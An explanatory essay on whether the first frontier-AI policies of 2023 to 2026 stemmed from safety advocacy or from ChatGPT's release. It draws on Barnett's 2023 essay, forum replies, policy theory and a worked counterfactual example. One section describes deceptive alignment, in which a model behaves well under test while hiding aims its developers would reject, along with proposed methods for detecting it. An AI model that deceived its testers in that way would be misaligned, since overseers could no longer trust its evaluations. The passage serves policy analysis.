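# Did AI policy advances come from advocates or from events like the release of ChatGPT?

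## Which policies are in dispute, and what might have caused them?

Between 2023 and 2026, governments adopted their first policies aimed at the most capable AI systems, the large general models that a few companies train at great expense. Earlier AI policy had mostly dealt with particular uses, such as hiring software or face recognition. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that drew sudden public and political attention to AI. Microsoft's Bing chatbot and OpenAI's GPT-4 model sustained that attention in early 2023. For some years before ChatGPT's release, a small set of organisations had also been trying to persuade governments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Since both the advocacy and the releases preceded the policies, the order of events doesn't show which caused them.

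The disagreement is easiest to assess by asking which of the four disputed policies would exist today if no organisation had been working on AI risk in 2022. The table gives their status between October and December 2026.

| Policy | Date | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | Developers of the most powerful models had to report on training and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
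| AI safety institutes | From November 2023 | Government staff test new models; in Britain, companies share them voluntarily | Operating; the British one is growing, the American one has no permanent head |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Law in force August 2024, these duties from August 2025 | Developers document their models; those with the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | In force |
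| US state laws on frontier developers | California, September 2025; then New York and Illinois | In California, developers publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | California's in force since 1 January 2026; New York's starts 1 January 2027; Illinois has enacted its law |

The disputed part of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) concerns "dual-use foundation models", though the order's eight principles also cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Such models are broadly trained, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's three examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make biological or similar weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading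 human control through deception. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*.

The institutes have survived, but with very different levels of support. Britain founded its own in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. The British institute tests models before release but has no legal power to require companies to provide them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists that missing power among ten gaps in British oversight. The government is still increasing the institute's funding, most recently by £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American institute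 is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

In Europe, the disputed rules are the chapter on general-purpose AI in the AI Act, a much larger law that mostly concerns particular uses of AI. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining companies under these rules in August 2026.

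The state laws are the newest of the four, and their future is the least certain. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation and puts heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

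The federal government has tried several times to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). No federal statute overrides them so far. As first written, the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding new duties of this kind, but its Democratic co-author is now rewriting it to displace only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A comprehensive federal law seems unlikely to pass soon. Two of the three speakers at a December panel doubted that Congress would pass one within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take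 Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### How the laws pick out a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology moves, but legislators need to write a test that a company can apply before it knows what its model can do. They commonly use a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply. This computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is roughly one step of arithmetic on the kind of numbers computers use for decimals.

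The executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, pending a better test from the Commerce Department. California uses the same figure. A single chip doing a quadrillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach it, so only companies with very large data centres come near. The amount of computation that went into a model is a proxy for its danger, which depends on what the model can do.

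The EU started with a different term, "general-purpose AI model", which means a model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The AI Act's basic duties apply to such models whether or not they are at the frontier. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that it carries "systemic risk" and adds heavier duties.

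### The candidate causes

Seven causes come up in arguments about these policies, and most accounts mix several.

- News about AI capabilities. Biden gave this as a reason in the order itself, writing that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment".
- Public alarm, which voters can turn into pressure on politicians. In 2023 an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction both fed it. By November 2026 it had reached the ballot box: Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of American voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.
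- Statements by the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to require licences for developing advanced AI, and leading firms made voluntary safety promises to the Biden administration.
- Officials' own convictions. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, saw the governor veto his first bill on advanced models, SB 1047, and came back with SB 53.
- Rivalry between governments. A country may act early so that it, and not a competitor, sets the international pattern. The executive order has a section on American leadership, and Britain plans to make control of AI the main goal of its G20 year in 2027.
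- Advocates for safety, meaning organisations and funded networks that work to change AI policy because of severe or catastrophic risk.
- Advocates for civil rights, workers or consumers. An example is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has opposed each federal attempt to override state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts.

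The last two groups sometimes support the same bill, but in 2023 they were often rivals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, dismissed the catastrophic scenarios as "speculative science fiction" and feared they would distract Congress from harms already happening. The executive order cites the Blueprint, so anyone who credits "advocates" with the order needs to specify which advocates they mean.

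Politico's 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* is the best-known description of the safety advocates, and it is hostile to them. It centers on the funder Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance and which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement. It set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before the center's launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. In the spring of 2023, it gave the RAND Corporation, an older and much larger research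 institute, over $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity.

These organisations may not all count as advocates. The Center for AI Safety plainly does. Horizon's director told Politico that the fellowship pursues no particular policy goals and doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, although a 2022 document from the funder said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. CSET and RAND both said that donors do not shape their findings. A narrow definition of "advocates" covers only a few small organisations with modest budgets. A wider one includes much of the technical expertise that Washington was drawing on, which makes advocates seem responsible for more of the policy.

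The other causes also overlap. Jason Matheny founded CSET, then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, then ran RAND. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from a RAND researcher, among others, "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". These examples could be classed as officials' convictions or as advocacy, and an argument that simply counts causes will go wrong if it chooses one category without explaining why.

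### Events, windows and baselines

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, widely noticed event that pushes an issue up governments' agendas. The standard examples are disasters such as oil spills and earthquakes. The release of ChatGPT is an unusual example because it did no visible damage to anyone.

A more typical case came in November 2026, when a cyberattack that used AI tools led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that days later Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) thought it took both the attack and a letter from the AI Security Institute to move him. One of the four disputed policies had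 created that institute.

A policy window is a limited period in which an issue has enough attention and political support for a prepared proposal to get through. The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon and is often used in AI policy. Leicht (2024) writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that organisations concerned with frontier AI saw such a window open after ChatGPT and worked hard to use it. The idea is compatible with both sides of the dispute, because a proposal can wait years for a window, and the event that opens one need not supply the proposal.

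Estimating how much advocates or events contributed requires a counterfactual baseline, which is what policy would have been if one cause had been absent and the rest of the world had carried on without it. That cause has to be defined narrowly. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, another leading AI company, so removing everyone who was worried about catastrophic AI might also remove ChatGPT, leaving no shock to compare. A usable baseline removes the organisations' policy work and the money for it, but keeps the companies, their models and the news about them.

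The baseline also has to account for substitutes. Both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it grew because Washington had too few staff with technical knowledge. Other programmes, including TechCongress, also place technologists in congressional offices. Without Horizon, some of the jobs it filled would presumably have gone to people with other priorities, and the civil rights groups would have had less competition for influence. That situation is harder to picture than one in which nobody gave advice.

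### Existence, timing, content and survival

Advocates, like any other cause, can affect whether a policy happens at all, when it happens, what it says, and whether it lasts. In recent cases, causes other than safety advocacy have had each of these effects.

Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had an existence effect, because it stopped a bill that California's legislature had passed from becoming law. Utah offers a possible timing effect. Doug Fiefia, a state representative, withdrew his AI safety bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back in the next session. If it passes then, whatever made him withdraw it will only have delayed it by about a year. California's two bills show a content effect. SB 1047 had a section on third-party audits, which SB 53 lacks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Something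 that happened between the two bills removed the audits, but SB 53 still became law. The 2024 presidential election had a survival effect on the executive order, which lasted less than fifteen months.

A single policy can show some of these four effects without the others. Evidence that an advocate drafted a clause establishes an effect on content, but not whether the government would have acted without the draft. Even if some regulation was bound to come, advocates may still have changed its content, since it might otherwise have dealt with deepfakes and hiring software. Whether a policy survived can also be a misleading measure, because parts of a policy sometimes remain in use after it ends. The executive order is no longer in force, but its figure of 10^26 operations is now in California's law and in the FRONTIER Act before Congress.

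## What is the case that regulation would have come by default?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the AI forecasting group Epoch, argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) that governments would probably have regulated AI substantially whether or not safety advocates had pushed them. He was writing mainly for effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with its money and careers and has produced many safety advocates. He published the essay on the day Britain opened its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, in what the Columbia Journalism Review called a big week for AI regulation, "or at least, the idea of it". Biden signed his executive order on AI the same week.

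He thought that many of them had long relied on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity", the usually unstated premise that society will either miss the risks of AI until it is too late or do little about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of an AI catastrophe, came close to stating it openly. In a 2011 debate he pictured a small team building the decisive system in a basement, which would leave governments with nothing to react to until the end. In 2017 he argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for advanced AI, meaning no event after which everyone could urge action without looking foolish.

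Other people expected governments to see the danger and shrug. Barnett's example is a story from 2022 by Marius Hobbhahn, in which someone uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who had been calling this kind of expectation "sleepwalk bias" since 2016, found it implausible. People understand oil spills, he said, and don't expect one to lead to many more, whereas harm from a new and poorly understood technology that gets stronger every year would frighten them much more. (Oil spills are also a strange choice of forgettable event, being a standard example of a focusing event.)

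### Barnett's premises

Barnett gave three reasons for expecting a serious response. The first is that people think ahead and often take advice from well-informed experts. This is plausible as a general claim about governments, but some of the experts whom officials consulted in 2023 worked at CSET or RAND, with money from Open Philanthropy. If those experts count as advocates, their advice has to be left out of an estimate of what would have happened without advocates. Officials would presumably have consulted other experts, so there is still reason to expect some regulation, but those experts might have given different advice.

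His second premise is that capabilities will rise continuously and noticeably over years. Gradual progress gives researchers time to demonstrate failures in weaker models and officials time to get used to the subject. A commenter called SammyDMartin argued that specialists who found the danger obvious in 2021 saw governments doing nothing and wrongly inferred that they were incapable of acting. In SammyDMartin's view, officials hadn't understood the evidence, and they acted once they did. On this account, ChatGPT mattered because it gave non-specialists evidence for what specialists already believed.

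The third premise is that people naturally care about not being killed by AI. Polling since then supports a broader version of this. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters gave AI a worse net rating than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. But the worries that rank high with the public include job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Transformer argues that these connect to the advocates' fears about humans losing control. They may, but a politician could address them with a law on layoffs or face recognition, and they don't lead directly to a reporting duty for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

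All three premises rested on a view of history. Barnett told a commenter called JWS that governments will "generally regulate a new scary technology that comes out by default". JWS agreed, and blamed the opposite expectation on the libertarian leanings of the Bay Area's AI safety scene and its tendency to treat AI risk as a purely technical problem. JWS noted that even some of Open Philanthropy's forecasting models left out any political reaction to AI. Harrison Durland was less sure, and asked for case studies or base rates showing how often a burst of political talk leads to action. He feared that governments would delay action, water it down or divert it to lesser risks before moving on to the next crisis. Barnett offered no such count, so his view of history is a reasonable hunch.

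### The timing of the 2023 measures

The more specific argument is about timing. The pause letter, the extinction statement, a congressional hearing on AI risk, heavy press coverage, the executive order and the British summit all came within a year of ChatGPT's release, while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects. Barnett concluded that recent progress in language models had prompted most of this, "rather than any special push from EAs".

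The timing is evidence against the claim that advocacy alone was enough to produce the four disputed policies. Safety organisations had been working for years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and in that time no government adopted anything like these policies. If advocacy had been enough, the policies should have come earlier or at scattered times. Their clustering in 2023 strongly suggests that ChatGPT's release mattered a great deal.

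But the dates would look the same if policy needed both a shock and people ready to use it, so they don't show that advocates were unnecessary. Separating the two possibilities requires evidence other than the dates, such as who drafted the text, or how quickly a government with no prepared proposals could have produced one.

Another weakness of Barnett's list is that two of its items are advocacy. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group founded years before ChatGPT, organised the pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement. Barnett could fairly answer that neither text would have drawn so much attention without GPT-4, but they still can't serve as evidence that society reacted without pressure from advocates.

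### The replies

Several readers objected along these lines. One replied that the measures did not "just happen" and that people, many of them in the AI safety community, had put a huge amount of effort into them. This reader concluded that the community should do more of the same. Another said that most of the successes of the preceding months would not have happened without that effort. Neither named a decision that would have gone differently, so these replies are mostly testimony from people close to the work.

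Two named commenters tried to be more concrete. Ulrik Horn pointed to a think-tank ranking that placed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and the Future of Life Institute above Chatham House on AI. He suggested that politicians might have paid less attention, or decided worse, without them. This is weak evidence, as Siebe Rozendal pointed out. The ranking drew on a very large pool of journalists, donors and policymakers, and some obscure institutes did well in it. (Horn himself warned that he had not studied the method.)

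Rozendal's own argument was better. He thought years of groundwork by effective altruists had made the arguments about catastrophic risk credible and easy to find, so that eminent computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton could study them and then speak openly. If this is right, some of the expert alarm that seemed to arrive with ChatGPT was a delayed result of earlier advocacy. One could check this by finding out what those scientists had read and when they changed their minds.

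In the most useful reply, a reader looked at places where worries about catastrophic AI had little influence. China had been regulating AI anyway, and the EU had drafted its AI Act before those worries became widespread. The reader concluded that there was plenty of appetite for regulation without the safety advocates, but thought that some key provisions of the executive order clearly came from concern about catastrophic risk. Without that concern, the order would have looked more like the earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

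Barnett answered that this was the lesson he drew too. So he and some of his critics largely agreed that the United States would probably have done something about AI, but they agreed less about what it would have done. If the reader was right about the Blueprint, an order without the advocates might have dealt with discrimination, privacy and automated decisions, and might have had no reporting rule for the most powerful models. In that case, Biden would still have regulated AI, but the policy in dispute would not exist.

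Australia may fit the same pattern. A commenter on the forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* considered whether the advocacy group Good Ancestors had helped persuade the Australian government to consider founding a safety institute. The government's statements seemed to be mostly about deepfake pornography and threats to jobs, so the commenter thought the decision "might have just happened anyway". This is one person's reading of some press statements. Even if it is right, an institute founded to address deepfakes might not do the same work as one founded to address loss of control of AI.

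Barnett predicted that governments would adopt roughly the rules one would expect if mainstream AI safety researchers were in charge, but he also feared hasty, badly designed rules. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, in which Congress made it illegal to bypass copy protection even where nobody infringed a copyright. His prediction and his fear are consistent only if governments get the large risks right without help but get the details wrong, which seems to be what he meant. That's why he wanted people to work on the quality of regulation and stop worrying about whether it would exist.

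Some readers answered that most people in AI governance already worked on careful, well-targeted policy. Barnett agreed, and said he was mainly criticizing public advocacy, meaning campaigns that raise alarm among voters. This narrowed the practical disagreement a lot. It also weakened his essay as an argument that advocates did not matter, because the expert policy staff he wanted to keep at work are also advocates under the wider definition.

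Greg Colbourn's disagreement was more basic. He wanted a moratorium on advanced AI and was worried that the Bletchley summit had not even considered one. For someone with his view, it matters little whether mild rules would have come by default.

### The forecast about deception

Barnett chose a hard case to make his prediction testable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had told him that he did not expect governments to adopt any testing system that could withstand deceptive alignment, in which an AI model behaves well under test because it has learned to hide aims that its developers would reject. Testing for this is difficult because a model may pass either because it is safe or because it is good at pretending.

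Barnett gave a probability of 60 to 90 per cent that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. If AI had transformed the economy by then, he put it at 75 to 94 per cent. He listed methods that such rules might require:

- testing the model in a simulated environment;
- altering its internal numbers, which he compared to getting it drunk, and then questioning it;
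- having a second model act as a lie detector;
- examining its internal workings for hidden motives;
- making many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one would expose the rest.

Within days, the British government announced that its new institute would test for abilities such as deceiving human operators. SammyDMartin thought this came close to refuting the sceptics, because a major government was paying for such tests before anyone had found a real case of deceptive alignment. But SammyDMartin also expected the institute to work with groups like Apollo Research, a safety organisation that specialises in deceptive alignment, so a sceptic could count the announcement as a success for the safety community.

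In the United States, the executive order had named deception as a danger, but Trump revoked it. California's SB 53 comes closer to Barnett's forecast, because it requires developers to report a model that uses deception to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But this duty applies only after somebody has noticed the deception. No American law yet requires the sort of tests Barnett described, and SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's third-party audits, which might have been one way to check for deception. His forecast still has eight years to run, and so far it is neither confirmed nor in serious doubt.

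Even a correct forecast would not settle the dispute. A reader pointed out that Barnett was predicting what would happen given everything advocates do, while his thesis was about what would happen without them. Barnett replied that predicting the second was "relatively valueless", since advocates would almost certainly intervene. That may be good advice for planning, but it means his forecast can't test his thesis. If California requires deception tests in 2030 after a long campaign, Barnett will have won his bet, but the campaigners will say the requirement passed because of their work.

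Barnett also told his critics that the rules of 2023 reflected a technology that still had little effect on ordinary life, and that the rules would become stricter and broader as AI became more important. In April 2024 he repeated in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that the default response "will likely be strong". By then he worried that any advocacy by him would only push governments further past the right amount of regulation.

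American federal policy has since moved in the opposite direction. As models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, the federal government revoked its main rule on them and began trying to override the states. The EU and three American states fit Barnett's prediction better, since their rules arrived or took effect as the technology advanced. California seems to partly fit both his prediction and Durland's fear, because it passed a law, but only after a veto and in a weaker form.

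### Whether advocates moved too early

Barnett thought that regulation was likely to come without much of a push from advocates. Leicht, who works on AI policy at the think tank KIRA, argued in December 2024 that advocates had pushed too soon and made later regulation harder to pass. He doubted that two years of effort had much improved the chance of passing comprehensive safety legislation by 2028. The work had raised awareness, but he expected that to happen anyway, because AI would probably cause medium-sized harms before very large ones.

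He weighed this modest gain against several drawbacks. Rules for dangers that don't exist yet are unpopular because they require paperwork now but bring benefits only later. Warnings can also lose their effect. Advocates had relied heavily on the danger that AI would help people make pathogens, and some officials came to think it was more urgent than the evidence then justified. When studies suggested that the models of the time added little to the risk, the advocates lost credibility.

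Alliances also hurt safety advocates politically. In 2023 Sharmake, another of Barnett's commenters, was still surprised at how little party politics had affected the issue. A year later, according to Leicht, European safety advocates had helped rescue the whole AI Act to save its chapter on general-purpose models, and so shared the blame for the parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let opponents portray the bill as an attempt to protect jobs by slowing AI down. Many of the bill's critics kept fighting it even after its supporters had made real concessions. Leicht warned that these critics now knew one another and would organise faster next time.

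His warning has only partly held up. Less than a year later California enacted SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed with their own laws, so the opposition was not strong enough to stop state legislation. It may have helped weaken the laws, and federal attempts to override them are the kind of organised resistance he had in mind. It's less clear that early advocacy created this resistance. Companies and investors who dislike binding rules would have had reason to organise whenever such rules came close, and a campaign begun in 2028 might have faced the same opponents, who by then might have had more money.

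Leicht thought advocates should have used the political opening in 2023 to build and protect safety institutes, which drew little opposition and could advise governments with authority when the next opening came. His argument is about what advocates should have asked for, and it fits poorly with the idea that early advocacy was wasted.

Writers who want more advocacy think waiting is the larger risk. *Our current big stupid*, a forum post, argues that the movement is failing to prepare for when 40 per cent of people agree with it, and recommends emailing politicians now. It accepts much of Barnett's view of the public but denies that public support becomes policy without preparation. Its author reports sending only a few such emails and receiving no reply.

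*Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance and outreach?*, a post addressed to LessWrong readers, reports that the campaign group ControlAI wrote to British MPs and members of the House of Lords without an introduction, got 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement on extinction risk from AI. One in three is a high rate, but it leaves out everyone who never answered, and legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than average. Signing a statement is also a much smaller commitment for a politician than voting for a law. Still, the result suggests that some legislators were willing to take a public position and hadn't done so because nobody had asked them.

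Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, wrote in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI or of what it would take to prevent superintelligence. He has an obvious interest in saying this, since his organisation's work is to inform them. But if he is even partly right, SammyDMartin was too quick to say in 2023 that decision-makers now understood. AI had become famous in the more than three years since ChatGPT's release, but most politicians still hadn't learned the particular argument that safety advocates care about.

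Barnett and Leicht both assumed that AI will become dangerous gradually, and the choice between acting early and waiting depends heavily on that assumption. Leicht acknowledged that his view is less persuasive if capabilities jump suddenly, because there may then be no medium-sized disaster to learn from and no second window to act.

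## How can anyone tell what would have happened otherwise?

The dates of the 2023 policies can't show whether ChatGPT's release was enough on its own to produce them or also needed advocates with proposals ready. Political scientists have faced the same problem in studying oil spills, crime and health insurance. Their theories predict different patterns in the record on AI, although no theory can show what would have happened in a particular country.

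### Three theories of policy change

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) separates the problems officials attend to (the agenda) from the solutions they choose among (the alternatives). *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues, 2026) retells one of the book's opening stories. In the early 1970s, American officials were struggling with Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, and none of the several solutions in circulation seemed to fit. Then the head of a policy group happened to sit next to a senior member of the Nixon administration on a plane, heard him describe the problem, and suggested health maintenance organisations, a kind of private insurer. Within a few weeks the idea was on its way to becoming policy.

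Kingdon described problems, solutions and politics as three streams that run mostly separately until a policy window lets someone join them. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe this as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, where people can understand the same problem in more than one way. In early 2023, for example, an official who tried ChatGPT could have come away worried about jobs, school essays, disinformation or human survival, and the release did not determine which. A group with a finished proposal could therefore influence which problem a law addressed.

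If Kingdon's account holds for AI, the policy agenda should change suddenly after November 2022, but the main clauses of the new policies should come from older sources. Clauses that officials first devised in 2023 would be evidence against the account. Older sources would support it but wouldn't show that advocates mattered, since the clauses could also have come from companies, standards bodies or civil servants.

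The aeroplane story also shows how easily a single meeting can look decisive. Medicare was on the agenda before the flight, and if the two men had sat in different rows, someone else might have suggested the same thing a year later. Judging whether the conversation was necessary would require finding out who else had the idea and whether they could reach the White House.

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and tried to explain why only some of them changed policy. Part of his answer is that some events have advocates ready to use them. Earthquakes had an organised community of scientists and engineers pressing for preparedness, while hurricanes largely lacked one, and the political response differed accordingly. In a later paper, Birkland writes that a focusing event gives advocates rhetorical devices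 that make their arguments more effective. On this view, events have some of their effect through advocates, so it is a mistake to treat the two as competing explanations.

The events Birkland studied all did damage, but Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) apply his concept to the release of ChatGPT in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*. They describe it as a carefully staged product launch that let millions of people try the technology for themselves. They analysed 3.8 million tweets posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries in the first two months. People in programming and mathematical jobs tended to join the discussion early and respond favourably, while people whose work depends on writing joined later and were more sceptical. The discussion grew more critical over time, mainly because sceptics joined and only to a small extent because early enthusiasts changed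 their minds.

The pattern suggests that much of the early unease was about people's livelihoods, though Twitter users are not a cross-section of voters and the data end before GPT-4. The pattern also makes it harder to claim that the public "became alarmed", because a rise in alarm may only mean that different people have started talking.

The third theory, punctuated equilibrium, tries to explain why most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) attribute both the stability and the sudden change to limited attention. A government can deal with thousands of issues at once as long as specialists handle each one out of public view, and specialists mostly make small adjustments. The president and Congress can take up only a few issues at a time. When an issue reaches them, newcomers get involved,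 most of them wanting change, and they often overwhelm whoever was in charge before.

Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of American crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all increased together, while many cities had riots. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can identify any one of the three trends as the primary cause, because each reinforced the others. The same may be true of 2023, when newspapers covered both hearings and open letters, and the letters were cited at the hearings.

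They also compare policy to a sandpile, in which grains fall steadily until one, no different from the others, sets off a landslide. If ChatGPT was such a grain, then without it some later chatbot would probably have led to the same policy changes. This weakens the claim that ChatGPT's release was necessary, but it doesn't support the claim that advocates were. It fits better with the view that the steady improvement of AI models was the cause.

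The theory predicts a burst of AI policy activity on several fronts at once, followed by quieter years. Baumgartner and colleagues add that new institutions often outlast the attention that created them. A policy that sets up an agency should therefore be more likely to survive than one that relies on continued interest from political leaders. They also note that advocates who fail in one part of the American system can try another, so it is unsurprising when a proposal that Congress neglects is introduced in a state legislature. Kingdon's original book covers less of what happens after a policy is adopted, although Zohlnhöfer and Herweg report in *Alive and Kicking at 40* that scholars have since extended his framework to later stages of policymaking.

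All three theories share a weakness: they can fit almost any result. Researchers can explain a law's passage by saying the window was open, and its failure by saying the window had closed or the streams hadn't joined. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) question whether researchers using Kingdon's approach can get beyond a flexible metaphor and identify the causal effect of each element. Melnyk and colleagues have made one part of Kingdon's approach measurable. Two experts sorted about 4,000 tweets by US senators into problems, solutions and everything else, and agreed on roughly nine in ten, so trained readers can tell agenda from alternatives in practice. But the tweets' timing doesn't show why senators began to post about a problem.

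### How often shocks lead to law

Research on disasters partly answers Harrison Durland's request to Barnett for base rates. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) looked at 85 countries over eight years to see whether those hit more often or harder went on to improve their disaster policies. Their data covered 10,976 hazard events, with severity measured by deaths, economic losses and the number of people affected. They found that neither frequency nor severity was generally associated with better policy, after controlling for national income, hazard type and how good a country's policy was to begin with.

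This result is surprising because floods and earthquakes are visible, deadly and well understood, and governments know what to do about them. If such events don't reliably lead to better policy, the release of a chatbot that hurt almost nobody seems even less likely to do so on its own. Baumgartner and colleagues similarly conclude from American cases that an issue must reach the agenda before major change can happen, but that reaching it doesn't guarantee change, because reforms are often weakened when the time comes to decide.

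The comparison with AI is loose. Most of the 10,976 events were presumably of kinds their locations had seen before, while ChatGPT was new and drew worldwide attention at once. A few disasters could also have had very large effects even though there was no association across the 85 countries. And because the result concerns how policy varies with exposure, it doesn't show what percentage of shocks lead to a law. The result is a good reason to doubt that attention automatically leads to policy, but it can't be used to estimate with any confidence how likely that was in 2023.

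### Two causes and one law

To see what people disagree about when they argue over credit, suppose a country's chance of passing a law on frontier models depends on whether it has had a shock like ChatGPT and whether it has organised safety advocates.

| | No advocates | Advocates |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 2% | 5% |
| Shock | 20% | 50% |

Compared with a country that has neither, the shock alone adds 18 percentage points, the advocates alone add 3, and both together add 48. The combined effect is 27 points larger than the sum of the separate effects. This might be because the shock makes ministers want a law and the advocates have a workable draft.

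In the country that has both causes, removing the advocates lowers its chance from 50% to 20%, a loss of 30 points, while removing the shock lowers it to 5%, a loss of 45. Both figures correctly answer a counterfactual question, but they add up to 75 points, more than the 48 that the two causes produced together. The sum is larger because it counts the 27 points that require both causes twice, since removing either cause eliminates them.

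The same thing happens when looking back at laws that passed. Of a hundred countries with a shock and advocates, fifty pass a law. Only twenty would have passed one without advocates, so at least thirty of the fifty laws, or 60%, needed them. At least forty-five, or 90%, needed the shock. An advocate who says "this law probably wouldn't exist without us" and a sceptic who says "it almost certainly wouldn't exist without ChatGPT" can therefore both be right about the same law.

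People who want shares that add up to the total can use a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings. Each cause's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the causes could arrive. The shock adds 18 points if it comes first and 45 if it comes second, an average of 31.5. The advocates add 3 if they come first and 30 if they come second, an average of 16.5. The shares sum to 48, and each includes half of the 27 joint points.

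That even split is a convention. One could as reasonably divide the 48 points in proportion to the separate effects, giving the shock about 41 and the advocates about 7. Shapley's method also gives different answers depending on how finely one divides the causes. Suppose we list ChatGPT and GPT-4 separately, and neither has any effect without the other. The three causes can arrive in six orders. The advocates add 30 points in the two orders where they come last and 3 points in the other four, for an average of 12. Their share has fallen by more than a quarter, although nothing about the imagined country has changed.

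The shock did happen for the four disputed policies, so the useful comparison is between the two figures in the bottom row. Barnett in effect believes that the 20% should be much nearer to 50%, while his critics think it should be lower. The figure also depends on how narrowly the law is defined. A shock without advocates might produce some kind of AI law, such as one on deepfakes, 60% of the time, but might produce a law with a reporting duty for models above a compute threshold only 5% of the time.

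### When one cause would have been enough

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws, so no single senator's vote was necessary. Someone who asked what would have happened without each senator in turn would conclude that none of them made a difference. This is called overdetermination, which means that several causes were each enough to produce the result, so removing any one changes nothing.

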